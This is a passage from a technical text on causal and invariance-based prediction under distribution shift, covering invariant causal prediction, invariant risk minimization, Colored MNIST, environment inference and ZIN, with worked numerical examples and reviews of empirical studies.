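| None | – | – | 2 and 5 | No |
| X1 only | 1 | 1 | 1 and 1 | Yes |
| X2 only | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.67 and 0.83 | No |
| X1 and X2 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | Yes |

X1 alone and the pair X1 and X2 both pass. The pair passes because no intervention has targeted X2 yet, and its error is half that of X1 alone. Only X1 is in both subsets, so the procedure correctly reports X1. In a third environment with w = 4, the best weights on the pair would be 0.8 and 0.2, so the pair would fail as well.

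A set of p variables has 2^p subsets, so testing them all is feasible only for small p. Later methods for images learn a representation instead.

### What the guarantee covers

With probability at least 1 − α, every variable that the procedure reports belongs to S*. This holds because S* is one of the subsets tested, and the test wrongly rejects it with probability at most α. If S* is accepted, the variables common to all accepted subsets must belong to it. The guarantee holds regardless of the number of subsets, because errors in the other tests can't add a false cause to the result when S* is accepted.

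The guarantee does not rule out missed causes. If all environments are identical, the empty subset passes and the procedure reports no causes. Peters and colleagues compared the procedure with other methods in 100 simulated settings, with 1,000 datasets each. It reported a false cause at most about 5% of the time, as intended, while every other method had an error rate of 40% or more in some settings. But it was best at finding exactly the right set in only 23 settings, while a method that exploits non-Gaussian noise was best in 54.

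How many causes the procedure can find depends on the interventions. For linear models with Gaussian noise, Peters and colleagues prove that unlimited data reveal all direct causes under any of these conditions:

- For each variable other than Y, some environment sets that variable alone to a fixed value that differs from its usual mean.
- For each variable other than Y, some environment changes the noise of that variable alone, in its mean or its variance.
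- A single additional environment disturbs the noise of all variables other than Y at once, by random amounts.

If one direct cause of Y depends directly on all the others, intervening on it alone is enough to identify all of Y's direct causes, barring exact coincidences in the parameter values. Intervening on an effect of Y only rules out that effect as a direct cause.

Without the requirement that the fixed value differ from the mean, the procedure can miss direct causes. Suppose Y = A + B + noise, where B = −A + noise and the noises in A and B have the same distribution with mean zero. If one environment sets A to 0 and another sets B to 0, the distribution of Y never changes. The empty subset therefore passes the invariance test, and the procedure finds neither cause, even though both were intervened on.

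Without interventions, a researcher can still create environments by splitting the data, provided that the splitting variable is not an effect of Y. Peters and colleagues did this with records of 4,739 American pupils, splitting them by whether they lived more than 10 miles from a four-year college. The target was whether a pupil later earned a bachelor's degree. Of the 8,192 subsets of 13 attributes, 1,565 passed the invariance test. Two attributes had effects whose 90% confidence intervals excluded zero. A high test score made a degree more likely, and a father without a college degree made it less likely. Because the true causes are unknown, the example illustrates the method but cannot confirm that its answer is right.

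### Deleting genes in yeast

Yeast allows a better check, because biologists can delete a gene and measure the effects. Peters and colleagues used measurements of the activity of 6,170 genes in 160 samples of ordinary yeast and in 1,479 strains that each lacked one gene. They treated the ordinary samples as one environment and the deletion strains as the other, and took each gene in turn as the target.

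To test predictions on new interventions, the researchers divided the deletions into three groups and predicted the effects of those in one group using data from the other two. They left out the strain in which the target gene was deleted, if there was one, so they knew from the design of the experiment, rather than from a statistical test, that no deletion in their data had hit the target directly.

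Testing all subsets of 6,170 genes is impossible, so they selected ten candidate causes for each target by an ordinary regression method, then tested subsets of up to three. They kept a target only if at least one subset fitted well, with a p-value above 0.1. A predicted cause counted as correct if deleting it pushed the target's activity into the lowest or highest 1% of its range in ordinary yeast. About 9.2% of all pairs meet this criterion.

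The method produced eight pairs that the researchers could check, and six were correct. Random guessing would get more than four right in fewer than one in 1,000 tries. Each of four competing methods got only one or two of its eight highest-ranked pairs right. Lowering the required p-value from 0.1 to 0.01 gave 21 pairs, of which nine were correct, so the check on fit mattered a good deal.

This is good evidence that invariance helps to find causes, though it comes from only eight pairs. It is weaker evidence for the formal guarantee, because two of the eight pairs failed even though the researchers had set the significance level to give a 99% chance of no false pairs if all assumptions held. They think hidden variables or non-linear relations probably violate the assumptions, though measurement noise could also make a correct pair look false. The criterion also counts indirect effects, so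 the six successes do not show that the causes were direct.

### What acceptance and rejection mean

The procedure can return no variables for two reasons. Many subsets may pass the test but have no variable in common, usually because the environments are too similar. Alternatively, every subset may fail. Unless this happens by chance, the assumption is false for the training environments. Either something changed the target's equation, a relevant cause is missing, or the relation is not linear, and the test cannot distinguish among these explanations.

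When some subsets pass, an intervention that has not happened yet could still break the assumption. Take the two environments in the table, where the procedure correctly reports X1. In a new environment with v = 4 and w = 1, an intervention reverses the effect of X1, so that Y = −X1 + noise. These are the squared errors there:

| Prediction | Squared error in the new environment |
|---|---|
| X1 | 17 |
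| Always 0 | 5 |
| 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 | 4.5 |
| X2 | 1 |

The rule based on the true cause is now worse than ignoring the inputs, while the effect X2 predicts best because its own equation has not changed. If this environment had been in the training data with the other two, all four subsets would have failed and the procedure would have reported nothing, so the guarantee would have held but the team would have had no predictor.

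Peters and colleagues suggest a remedy for cases where interventions on the target are rare. If we assume that these interventions occurred in at most V of the training environments, we can accept a subset of predictors when it passes the invariance test with some V of those environments left out. The bound V must come from outside the data, and the remedy does not help with future environments.

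### When a common cause is hidden

A hidden cause of Y acts as part of the noise if it is independent of the recorded causes and has the same distribution in every environment. It causes problems when it also influences the recorded inputs.

Consider a job-training programme. Encouragement (Z) raises attendance (X), attendance raises earnings (Y), and unrecorded motivation (H) raises both attendance and earnings:

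- Z = noise with variance v
- X = Z + H, where H has variance 1
- Y = X + H + noise with variance 1

Two regions differ only in v, which is 1 in the first and 4 in the second. Attendance is the only recorded direct cause of earnings, but attendance alone fails the test because its regression weight is 1.5 in the first region and 1.2 in the second. Encouragement alone passes, with a weight of 1 and an error of 5 in both regions. Attendance and encouragement together also pass, with the rule 2X − Z and an error of 1 in both regions. Encouragement is the only variable in both passing sets, so the procedure reports it and misses attendance.

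The mistake is limited because encouragement is at least an indirect cause. Peters and colleagues prove that, as long as no effects cancel out exactly, hidden variables can lead the procedure to report indirect causes of Y but not variables that Y affects. They also describe a test that handles some hidden common causes by requiring only that Y minus a weighted sum of the inputs have the same distribution in every environment. With attendance as the only candidate, the variance of Y − γX is the same in both regions only when γ equals the true effect, 1. In general, the test requires a search over possible weights that grows exponentially with the number of inputs.

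### When the causal rule is the best worst-case choice

After finding the causes of Y, we still have to decide whether to predict from them alone. In the table of training environments, the rule with both inputs had half the error of the causal rule. In *A causal framework for distribution generalization*, Christiansen, Pfister and colleagues (2020) work out when the causal rule has the lower worst-case error despite being less accurate in training.

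Their answer depends on whether, in some possible environment, the inputs carry no information about the noise in Y. In our example, this happens if a broken sensor fills X2 with random numbers. The causal rule then has the lowest possible worst-case risk, because its risk equals the variance of the noise in Y in every environment, and no rule can do better in the environment with the broken sensor. For linear rules, Christiansen and colleagues show that the causal rule is also optimal if interventions can make the inputs vary without limit in every direction.

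With milder interventions, another rule can have a lower worst-case error than the causal rule. Suppose w, the variance of the noise in X2, can lie anywhere between 1 and 4. The rule 0.8·X1 + 0.2·X2 has a squared error of 0.64 + 0.04w, so its worst error is 0.8, compared with 1 for the causal rule. This advantage disappears when w reaches 9, and at w = 50 the rule's error is 2.64. Christiansen and colleagues prove more generally that a rule chosen for one set of interventions never has a higher worst-case risk than the causal rule on that set or a smaller one, but that it can do worse on a set that includes other interventions.

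Knowing the causal relation is still not enough if the inputs take new values. Suppose the wheat data cover up to 800 mm of rain a year, and a new region gets 1,200 mm. Yield there may keep rising, level off, or collapse because the fields flood. The target's equation is the same in both regions, but the data cover only part of it. Christiansen and colleagues prove that if the causal function can be any continuous function, then for any prediction rule there is a model that fits the training data perfectly but makes the rule's worst-case risk exceed the best achievable by an arbitrarily large amount.

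Filling this gap requires a further assumption. If the relation is linear, its values in the observed range determine it everywhere. A weaker assumption is that the slope's magnitude never exceeds some number K. Two such functions that agree over the observed range can differ by at most 2Kδ at a distance δ beyond it. If yield changes by at most half a tonne per hectare for each 100 mm of rain, two candidate functions could differ by up to half a tonne per hectare at 850 mm and four tonnes at 1,200 mm. The invariance test cannot narrow these differences, because it compares environments only at input values that occur in both.

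### Sixteen tasks with real data

In *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) checked whether causal predictors have an advantage in practice. They collected 16 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. For each task, they trained models on some environments and tested them on others.

They sorted the features using published research and, for two hospital tasks, advice from a medical practitioner:

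- **Causal** features almost certainly influence the target, and an influence in the other direction is hard to argue for.
- **Arguably causal** features include all the causal ones, those with influence in both directions, and those that plausibly but not certainly influence the target.
- **Anti-causal** features are almost certainly effects of the target.

The diabetes task, for instance, has 25 features, and its environments are groups of people of different races. Sex, education, marital status and former smoking count as causal, and high blood pressure counts as anti-causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, since insulin treatment can increase weight.

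In all 16 tasks, models with all features were at least as accurate, within the margin of error, as models with only causal or arguably causal features, in both old and new environments. Models with arguably causal features did at least as well as those with only causal features. In seven tasks, models with only causal features did little more than predict the more common answer. In seven tasks, their accuracy also fell significantly more in the new environment than that of models with all features. It fell less in only one task, where they simply predicted the more common answer. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new environments in all five tasks where anti-causal features were available.

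Nastl and Hardt also ran invariant causal prediction on six of the tasks. It returned causes for only one, where the selected features did about as well as the hand-picked causal ones and worse than the arguably causal ones.

These results do not contradict the theory, as Nastl and Hardt stress. The theory guarantees that predicting from the causal features gives the lowest worst-case risk when all causes are recorded and other variables may change without limit, while the tasks measure accuracy in particular new environments. But the results do show that a practitioner with ordinary tabular data should not expect an advantage from dropping non-causal features. One possible reason, according to Nastl and Hardt, is that if environments are merely reweightings of one another, the best classifier for one is the best for all. This requires the weights to depend only on the inputs, because weights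 that also depend on the target can change the best prediction for a given input.

### How often the target's relation to the inputs shifts

In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) measured how often real environments differ in more than the mix of inputs. Their benchmark, WhyShift, uses US census and traffic data, with states, cities or years as environments. For each pair of environments, they split the loss of accuracy into a part due to a different mix of inputs and a part due to a different relation between Y and the inputs.

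They found 169 pairs where accuracy fell by more than 8 percentage points. In 87% of these, the changed relation accounted for more than half of the drop (their introduction gives 80%). Because they selected pairs with large drops, we can't infer from this how common such changes are between two randomly chosen states. They also found that the relation carried over well in several older benchmarks that compare demographic groups.

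The relation between Y and all the inputs can change even when the equation for Y does not. In the three-variable example, changing the noise in X2 shifts the best weights from 0.5 and 0.5 to 0.8 and 0.2, but the equation for Y stays the same. Liu and colleagues suspect that missing variables cause such changes, and one of their cases supports this. A model trained to predict incomes in California was 81.7% accurate there and 71.4% accurate in Puerto Rico, and the changed relation accounted for 89% of the drop in accuracy. Adding a census variable for how well people speak English reduced the drop from 10.3 points to 2.1, so the relation had differed largely because the original inputs left out a relevant variable.

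Unrecorded causes of Y are as serious a problem for invariant causal prediction as a change in the equation for Y. In either case, there may be no set of recorded variables whose relation to Y stays the same across environments, and predicting Y from only its known causes does not help.

### Replies to the negative result

One reply to Nastl and Hardt is that the shifts in their tasks were too mild. In the three-variable example, the rule 0.5·X1 + 0.5·X2 has an error of 0.25 + 0.25w, which exceeds the causal rule's error only if the noise variance in X2 more than triples. Nastl and Hardt also found in simulations that causal features become the best choice only when the shift is strong.

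Another reply is that the features were misclassified. Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, examined three tasks with especially large performance gaps between causal features and all features. Many features classed as causal, such as place of birth and race in the income task, were among those whose relation to the target changed most. For many features classed as non-causal, that relation hardly changed. They conclude that either the classification is wrong or there are hidden common causes, and that the advantage of using all features in such data is unsurprising.

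Nastl and Hardt had anticipated part of this objection. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets of features in each task. Almost none of these feature sets did significantly better than the full set. The exception was in predicting whether pupils answer a question correctly, where leaving out the skill that the question tests improved accuracy in new environments. That skill is clearly a cause, so the exception does not favour causal predictors. The random subsets are a useful check because they do not depend on anyone's causal judgement, but 500 is a tiny sample of the 8.4 million subsets in the income task, and no subset can include a cause that was not recorded.

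Machlanski and colleagues also report a simulation that favors causal features. They generate the target as y = ax + s·(b·r) + noise, where x is the causal feature and r stands for several features that they call non-causal. Using all features gives better predictions when s = 1 in both training and test data, but using only x is better when s changes to −1 in the test data. However, if the formula is read as a structural equation, r is also a cause of y, and reversing s changes the target's own equation. The simulation therefore shows that stable features predict better than unstable ones, but not that the stable features are the causes.

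Hidden common causes could explain why non-causal features help. In *When Shift Happens*, Reddy, Rubio-Madrigal and colleagues (2025) simulate environments that differ in the average value of a hidden variable that influences both X and Y. Y rises with X within each environment, but a regression on the pooled data shows Y falling as X rises. Several invariance-based methods give the same wrong result. Adding summary statistics of X for each environment restores the correct direction, and adding a recorded variable that carries information about the hidden one improves predictions further.

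In the job-training example, suppose average motivation is 3 units higher in a new region. Predictions from encouragement alone are then 6 units too low on average, and their squared error rises from 5 to 41. The rule 2X − Z keeps its error of 1, because the difference between attendance and encouragement measures motivation. A feature can therefore be worth including because it stands in for a missing cause. But this also relies on an invariance. If attendance starts to depend on something else, such as bus fares, it no longer measures motivation in the same way.

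Later work also separates finding causes from predicting well. A revised version of *Invariant Causal Set Covering Machines* (2023) uses six of the datasets, with Nastl and Hardt's list of causes, to test a classifier built from simple yes-or-no rules. When the classifier was required to be invariant, it generally kept adding causal features as it grew, while the number in the ordinary version could level off. The paper also notes that using only causal features lowers accuracy, which creates a trade-off between understanding and predicting. *How Useful is Causal Invariance for Domain Adaptation in Finite-Sample Settings?* (2026) studies the question when the learner also has some data from the new environment.

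Nastl and Hardt point to two tasks where causal methods may still prove useful: predicting deaths from pneumonia among patients outside hospital, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the clinical information system. In the second task, people know in advance that staff will record data differently, while the course of the illness should stay the same. Causal diagrams can express this knowledge by marking the mechanisms that differ between environments.

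## Invariant risk minimization: how many environments are needed and how different they must be

Invariant causal prediction tests subsets of recorded variables, which is impractical for the pixels of a photograph. In invariant risk minimization (IRM), Arjovsky and colleagues instead try to learn a representation for which the same prediction rule is best in every training environment. Whether this rule also works in new environments depends largely on how varied the training environments are.

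### The objective and its practical version

Let Φ be the representation and w the prediction rule, so that the predictor is w(Φ(X)). IRM chooses both so as to

minimize Σ R_e(w∘Φ), summed over the training environments e,

on the condition that, for every e in E_tr, no other rule on Φ has a lower risk in e than w.

The sum is the training error that ERM minimizes, and the condition defines an invariant predictor across E_tr. Both are necessary, because a representation that maps every image to the same value can meet the condition while predicting nothing. With a single training environment, the condition has no effect, as *Feature Matching Intervention* (2025) points out, so IRM reduces to ERM.

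Checking the condition means finding the best rule in each environment for every representation under consideration, which is rarely feasible for a neural network. IRMv1, the practical version, uses a penalty instead:

minimize Σ [R_e(Φ) + λ·D_e(Φ)²],

where D_e(Φ) is the derivative of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w at w = 1.

Here Φ is the whole predictor, and w is a number that multiplies its output. D_e measures how the risk in e would change if all predictions were scaled up slightly. For the usual loss functions, it is zero exactly when no rescaling of the predictions would reduce the risk in e. The number λ determines how heavily a nonzero D_e is penalized. With λ = 0, IRMv1 is the same as ERM, while a large λ favours predictors that need no rescaling in any environment, even if their training error is higher.

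A more obvious penalty would be the distance between w and the best rule in each environment. Arjovsky and colleagues rejected it because it can change abruptly, whereas the penalty in IRMv1 changes smoothly. As a representation shrinks an environmental feature towards zero, the best rule gives it an ever larger weight to compensate, so the distance grows until the feature disappears, then suddenly drops. An algorithm that improves a predictor in small steps would therefore move away from the right answer.

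In the three-variable example, where X1 causes Y and Y causes X2, the rule aX1 + bX2 has

D_e = 2[σ²(a² + 2ab + 2b² − a − 2b) + b²].

In one environment, the rules with D_e = 0 form an ellipse in the plane of a and b. The ellipse contains the ERM solution for that environment, so the penalty does not exclude it. D_e is zero at both σ² = 10 and σ² = 20 only if b = 0 and a is 0 or 1. Two environments therefore leave only two rules, "always predict 0" and "predict X1", and the second has the lower training error.

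The penalty only tests whether rescaling helps, which is a weaker condition than the original. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) shows that this scalar version can fail even with representative training environments. The objective can also have several local minima, so the result may depend on where training starts.

### Which environments the method is meant for

Arjovsky and colleagues call the changes that produce the environments in E_all "valid interventions". A valid intervention may change anything except the expected value of Y given its direct causes, as long as it creates no causal loops and keeps the variance of the noise in Y within a finite range. The noise level may vary because it does not affect the best prediction.

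According to Arjovsky and colleagues, under this definition the predictor that is invariant across E_all is also the one with the lowest possible worst-case risk and the one that predicts Y from its direct causes alone. They did not spell out a proof for the worst-case risk. In *Empirical or Invariant Risk Minimization?*, Ahuja, Wang and colleagues (2020) proved a version for squared error under two additional assumptions. The variance of Y given the invariant representation must be the same in every environment, and, as in the result of Christiansen and colleagues, the other inputs must add nothing to the prediction of Y in at least one environment.

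### Linear general position

For linear models, Arjovsky and colleagues state precisely how varied the training environments must be. They assume that Y = γ·Z1 + ε, where Z1 contains the stable features and the noise ε has mean zero and is independent of Z1. The environmental features, Z2, may correlate with Z1 and ε in any way, and these correlations may change between environments. The learner receives only d inputs X, each of which may mix Z1 and Z2, but some linear function of X must recover Z1. A linear representation of rank r keeps r linearly independent combinations of the inputs and discards d − r directions.

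The training environments lie in linear general position of degree r if

- there are more than d − r + d/r of them, and
- for every non-zero vector x, the vectors E_e[XXᵀ]x − E_e[Xε], one for each training environment e, span more than d − r dimensions.

The second requirement ensures that a wrong linear rule fails in at least one training environment. Suppose the rule's weights differ from the correct ones by x. The vector for environment e is then half the gradient of the rule's squared error in e. For the rule to look optimal in every training environment, all these gradients must lie in the d − r dimensions that the representation discards, because otherwise changing the weights on the combinations it keeps would reduce the error in some environment. Gradients that span more than d − r dimensions cannot all lie in the discarded ones.

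Each new environment in general position removes one degree of freedom from the set of predictors that look invariant. By the theorem, if a representation of rank r gives an invariant predictor across training environments in general position of degree r, that predictor is also invariant across E_all, the set of all environments.

The number of environments required depends strongly on the rank. For ten inputs it is as follows:

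| Rank r | d − r + d/r | Environments needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19 | 20 |
| 2 | 13 | 14 |
| 5 | 7 | 8 |
| 10 | 1 | 2 |

The theorem is stated for "at least" d − r + d/r environments, but it also requires general position, which takes more than that number. A higher rank r reduces the number of environments needed, but a practitioner cannot simply choose it. With ten inputs, a representation of rank 10 keeps all their information, so it can be invariant only if the best weights on all the inputs are the same in every training environment, in which case there would be nothing to discard.

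Arjovsky and colleagues also prove that the second requirement almost always holds, meaning that the matrices E_e[XXᵀ] that violate it form a set of measure zero. If these matrices were drawn at random from a continuous distribution, a violation would have probability zero. But real environments can be identical in some respect. For example, ten hospitals may differ in many ways but all use the same brand of scanner, so their data contain no variation in scanner brand.

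With enough data, one could compute the gradients for any candidate rule and count the dimensions they span, so diversity is partly checkable within the linear model. However, one cannot verify from the data that Y = γ·Z1 + ε holds with the same γ outside the training environments.

The condition is sufficient but not necessary. In the three-variable example, d = 2 and r = 1, so the theorem requires more than three environments, although two were enough. No number of environments that differ only in σ² would meet the condition, because the rule "always predict 0" looks invariant in all of them. IRM still finds X1 there, since the training error rules out the zero rule. In a larger simulation, Arjovsky and colleagues used 20 inputs, half causes of Y and half effects, and only three training environments. IRM estimated the weights more accurately than ERM and invariant causal prediction in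 all eight variants, which included hidden common causes and scrambled inputs.

### Beyond linear models

Arjovsky and colleagues hoped to prove a similar theorem for nonlinear representations, in which each environment would again remove one degree of freedom. They report that they could not formulate a nonlinear version of general position and prove that it holds almost everywhere. The linear theorem therefore doesn't cover neural networks, for which they designed the method.

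Ahuja and colleagues let Y be a polynomial of degree p in the stable features. Their guarantee requires on the order of n^p environments, where n is the number of inputs, so ten inputs and a cubic relation require on the order of a thousand. They also showed that a number of examples proportional to 1/ε² is enough for IRM to get within √ε of the correct weights. ERM stays wrong even with unlimited data if it can use an effect of Y or a feature that shares a hidden cause with Y.

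Arjovsky and colleagues did not prove that so many environments are necessary, even for linear models. *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020) gives a lower bound for a linear classification model. Unless there are more environments than environmental features, the best solution to the IRM problem will use some of those features. *Iterative Feature Matching* (2021) shows that IRM still needs linearly many environments under additional structure that lets another algorithm use far fewer.

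Arjovsky and colleagues call their theorem pessimistic. They suspect that in many real problems, only a representation that captures the causal features can have the same relation to the target in even two environments. Their main evidence is an experiment with images.

### Colored MNIST

MNIST is a standard collection of handwritten digits in greyscale. Arjovsky and colleagues turned it into a yes-or-no task with a misleading colour:

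1. Give each image a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip this label with probability 25%. The result is the final label, which the classifier has to predict.
3. Choose a colour that matches the final label, red for 1 and green for 0, but swap it in a fixed share of cases. This share is 20% in the first training environment, 10% in the second and 90% in the test environment.

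The label noise in step 2 makes shape a worse predictor than colour in training. A classifier that reads every digit correctly is right 75% of the time in all three environments. One that looks only at colour is right an average of 85% of the time in training, but only 10% in the test environment.

| Method | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| IRM | 70.8% | 66.9% |
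| ERM on greyscale images | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Best possible invariant predictor | 75% | 75% |

ERM's accuracy on the test images is far below chance, so it must have relied mainly on colour. IRM's accuracy falls only four points from training to test and comes within about six points of the greyscale model's. IRM still depends on colour to some extent, mostly in its very confident predictions. Arjovsky and colleagues suspect that these predictions are too rare in the training data for small differences between environments to be measurable.

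Here the IRMv1 penalty depends on whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy in each environment. Suppose a classifier uses only colour and assigns a probability of 85% to the label that the colour suggests. This is too low in the environment where colour is right 90% of the time and too high in the one where it is right 80% of the time. Scaling up the classifier's outputs would reduce its loss in the first environment, and scaling them down would reduce its loss in the second, so it incurs a penalty in both. A classifier that uses only shape and assigns 75% incurs no penalty, because shape is right 75% of the time in both environments.

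Colour is in effect a single environmental feature, so two environments satisfy the lower bound for linear models, which requires more environments than environmental features. Two would be far too few for the linear theorem if we counted each pixel as a feature.

The researchers also knew in advance which link would stay the same, because they made the link between colour and label vary and kept the link between shape and label fixed. The two training environments differ in no other systematic way. The experiment shows that IRM can exploit such a difference in images, but people with a real dataset rarely know whether their environments differ in the right respect. The researchers also had to choose λ and other settings, and which values they choose depends on what data they may use to choose them.

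Ahuja and colleagues varied how colour is linked to the label. When a hidden common cause produces the link, IRM errs on about 45% of the test images and ERM on about 70%, so IRM is only slightly better than guessing. In a version without label noise, colour and label are linked only because images with matching colours were more likely to enter the training set. The best prediction for a given image is then the same in every environment, and IRM has no clear advantage over ERM, as their theory predicts.

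### Dividing the data is an assumption too

Splitting the coloured training images randomly into two environments would hide the variation that IRM needs. Colour would predict the label correctly 85% of the time in both environments and shape 75%, so IRM would learn colour. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that a spurious feature can look invariant when the environments do not vary the right factors.

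Grouping records by a cause of Y can destroy an invariance, as we saw with grouping by an effect of Y. Suppose two annotators produced the labels, one mislabelling 20% of the digits and the other 30%, and colour follows whatever label the annotator chose. If we treat each annotator as an environment, shape agrees with the label 80% of the time in one and 70% in the other, while colour agrees 85% of the time in both. IRM will then discard shape and keep colour, the wrong feature, even though the images and labels are the same as before and the annotators really do differ.

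Arjovsky and colleagues acknowledge both problems. They require training environments that are diverse but share the invariance of interest, and a method that takes the environments as given cannot ensure this. *Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026), a later essay by one of the inventors of IRM, says that one can approach the same problem by deciding which changes a law should hold under or by looking for the variables that belong in the law. Someone who divides a dataset into environments takes the first approach, whether deliberately or not.

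### Inferring the environments

Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, try to find a useful division automatically, for data that come without environment labels. Their method has three steps:

1. Train a reference model, usually by ERM, on all the data.
2. Keep this model fixed and assign the examples to two environments in the way that makes the model's IRM penalty as large as possible.
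3. Train a new model with IRM, or a similar method, on these two environments.

If the reference model relies only on colour, the division that violates invariance most puts all images whose colour agrees with the label in one environment and all the others in a second. Colour's accuracy then differs much more between the environments (100% and 0%) than it did originally (80% and 90%), while shape is 75% accurate in both new environments. On Colored MNIST, the method reached a test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the original environments and 13.8% for ERM.

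Inferring environments also helped on Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures pasted onto backgrounds of land or water. Most training pictures show waterbirds on water or landbirds on land, and only 56 show a waterbird on land. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 60.3% with ERM to 78.7%, compared with 84.6% for a method with access to the true groups. The inferred environments worked better when the researchers stopped training the reference model early, probably because networks learn easy features such as background colour first.

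These results depend on the reference model relying on the spurious feature, because the method in effect trains the final model to avoid whatever the reference model learned. Creager and colleagues tested this by changing the label noise in Colored MNIST. Above 20% noise, their method did at least as well as IRM with the original environments. Below 10%, shape predicts the label better than colour does, so ERM relies on shape and does well. Environment inference then produces environments in which the link between shape and label varies, and the final model fails.

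### Two worlds that the pooled data cannot separate

Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022), in *ZIN*, show that every method without environment labels needs some assumption of this kind. They compare two ways of generating coloured digits, each with two equally large environments:

| | Shape agrees with the label | Colour agrees with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Shape is stable | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
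| Colour is stable | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |
| Pooled data, in both cases | 75% | 85% |

The pooled data are the same in both cases. Shape and colour both agree with the label in 63.75% of the examples, only shape agrees in 11.25%, only colour in 21.25%, and neither in 3.75%. An algorithm given only the pooled images and labels must therefore treat the two cases alike, although it should use shape in one and colour in the other.

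This example has a similar structure to the coat-colour one, except that the environment labels help here. They did not help there because the two training countries were the same in both worlds. Lin and colleagues trained several methods on both kinds of data, then tested them in an environment where the unstable feature agreed with the label only 10% of the time.

| Method | Environment labels | Test accuracy, shape stable | Test accuracy, colour stable |
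|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Environment inference | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the stable feature alone | No | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Environment inference discards colour in both cases, so it performs very poorly when colour is the stable feature. ERM performs poorly in the other case because it relies on colour. Only IRM, which is given the environment labels, does well in both.

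Lin and colleagues also prove that for any pooled distribution produced by a process of this type, another process produces the same distribution but has different invariant features. More data cannot remove this ambiguity, so a method that works without environment labels needs another source of information, such as an assumption that networks learn environmental features first.

### What extra information is enough

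Full environment labels are not the only remedy. Lin and colleagues assume that each example comes with an additional variable Z, such as the time or place of a photograph. Their method, ZIN, learns to divide the data into environments as a function of Z alone, choosing the division that makes the invariance penalty largest. At the same time, it learns a representation that keeps the total of error and penalty low. (*Out-of-distribution Generalization for Total Variation based Invariant Risk Minimization* (2025), which builds on this method, describes the training environments as mixtures of a fixed number of basic ones.)

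For selecting features, Lin and colleagues prove that ZIN finds the invariant ones if Z meets two conditions, along with some technical assumptions:

- However we divide the data by Z, knowing the group does not improve the prediction of Y from the invariant features.
- For every environmental feature, some division by Z exists for which knowing the group does improve the prediction of Y from that feature.

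They also prove that ZIN fails if either condition is violated. It discards some invariant features if the first is violated and keeps some environmental ones if the second is. The annotators violate the first condition because their habits directly affect the label. In general, Z must not be a direct cause or a direct effect of Y. Z also cannot be the label itself or a serial number for each example, because these allow divisions that make any feature look unstable. Environment inference has the same problem because it assigns each example to an environment separately.

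The choice of Z affected ZIN's accuracy in classifying land cover from satellite images. Lin and colleagues trained classifiers on places outside Africa and tested them in Africa. ZIN was right 66.1% of the time when Z was location and 62.5% when Z was climate, compared with 58.3% for ERM. They say accuracy was lower with climate because climate itself helps to predict land cover, which violates the first condition.

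Another task was to recognise smiles in portraits in which smiling was artificially linked to gender. With one additional attribute as Z, ZIN's accuracy in the worst test environment was 47.6%, the same as ERM's. It rose to 63.5% with four attributes and 67.3% with seven. IRM, with environments based on gender, reached 75.0%. More attributes give ZIN more ways to divide the data, so one of them is more likely to reveal the variation.

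Nobody can check the first condition from the data without already knowing which features are invariant. Lin and colleagues recommend choosing Z using prior knowledge about how it relates to Y. This is usually easier than naming the environmental features. For example, a person may know that the date of a photograph doesn't change what a cow is, even if they don't know what else changed over the years.

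### When environments differ only a little

Correctly dividing the data into environments helps less when the environments are similar. Lin and colleagues simulated data in which a stable feature agrees with the label 90% of the time, while an environmental feature agrees 99.9% of the time in the first half of the period and less often in the second. With the true division, IRM had an accuracy of 85.5% in the worst test environment when the environmental feature's agreement fell to 70%, and 76.5% when it fell only to 90%.

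The three-variable example shows one reason. With σ² = 10 and 20, the total squared error over the two environments is 30 for the X1 rule and 1.9 for the pooled ERM rule. The X1 rule therefore scores better in IRMv1 only if λ is above about 41, where the penalty on the pooled rule outweighs its lower error. If the training values are 14 and 16 instead, the two totals stay the same, but λ must exceed 1,024 because the penalty on the pooled rule shrinks with the square of the difference between the environments. A huge λ could make up for this with unlimited data, but with limited data it also magnifies differences that are due to chance.

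Yoshida and Slavakis (2025), in *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation*, found another weakness, especially in large networks. They prove that if a predictor's total training risk is at most δ, then D_e² is at most 2Lδ in every training environment, where L limits how quickly the derivative can change. The bound holds because a smooth, nonnegative loss must be nearly flat where it is close to zero. A network that fits its training data almost perfectly therefore incurs almost no penalty, even if it relies entirely on environmental features.

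They also trained IRMv1 on simulated data with five causes and five effects of the target. Each environment has a number e that sets the spread of the causes and of the noise in the effects. The table gives the mean squared error of the learned weights, and its last column shows the results with their modified penalty.

| Values of e in training | IRMv1, weights on causes | IRMv1, weights on effects | Modified penalty, weights on causes |
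|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 and 2 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 1 | 0.80 | 0.46 | 0.22 |
| 0.2 and 0.6 | 1.42 | 0.69 | 1.01 |

The errors in the first row varied a lot between runs, but the trend is clear. With the most similar environments, IRMv1 had a larger error on the causes than a rule that ignored all the inputs, which would have an error of 1.

The modified penalty puts extra weight on the environment with the largest violation and can give the others negative weight, which imitates an environment outside the observed range. This only exaggerates existing differences between environments, so if all environments are identical, their penalties are equal and reweighting them changes nothing.

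Yoshida and Slavakis also tested the methods on four image datasets. On the two with artificial colours, ordinary IRMv1 was 34 and 46 points more accurate than ERM. On the other two, whose designers added no such shortcut, it was 1.2 points less accurate (PACS) and 0.7 points more accurate (VLCS). A variant of their penalty raised average accuracy over all four datasets from 68.2% to 69.3%.

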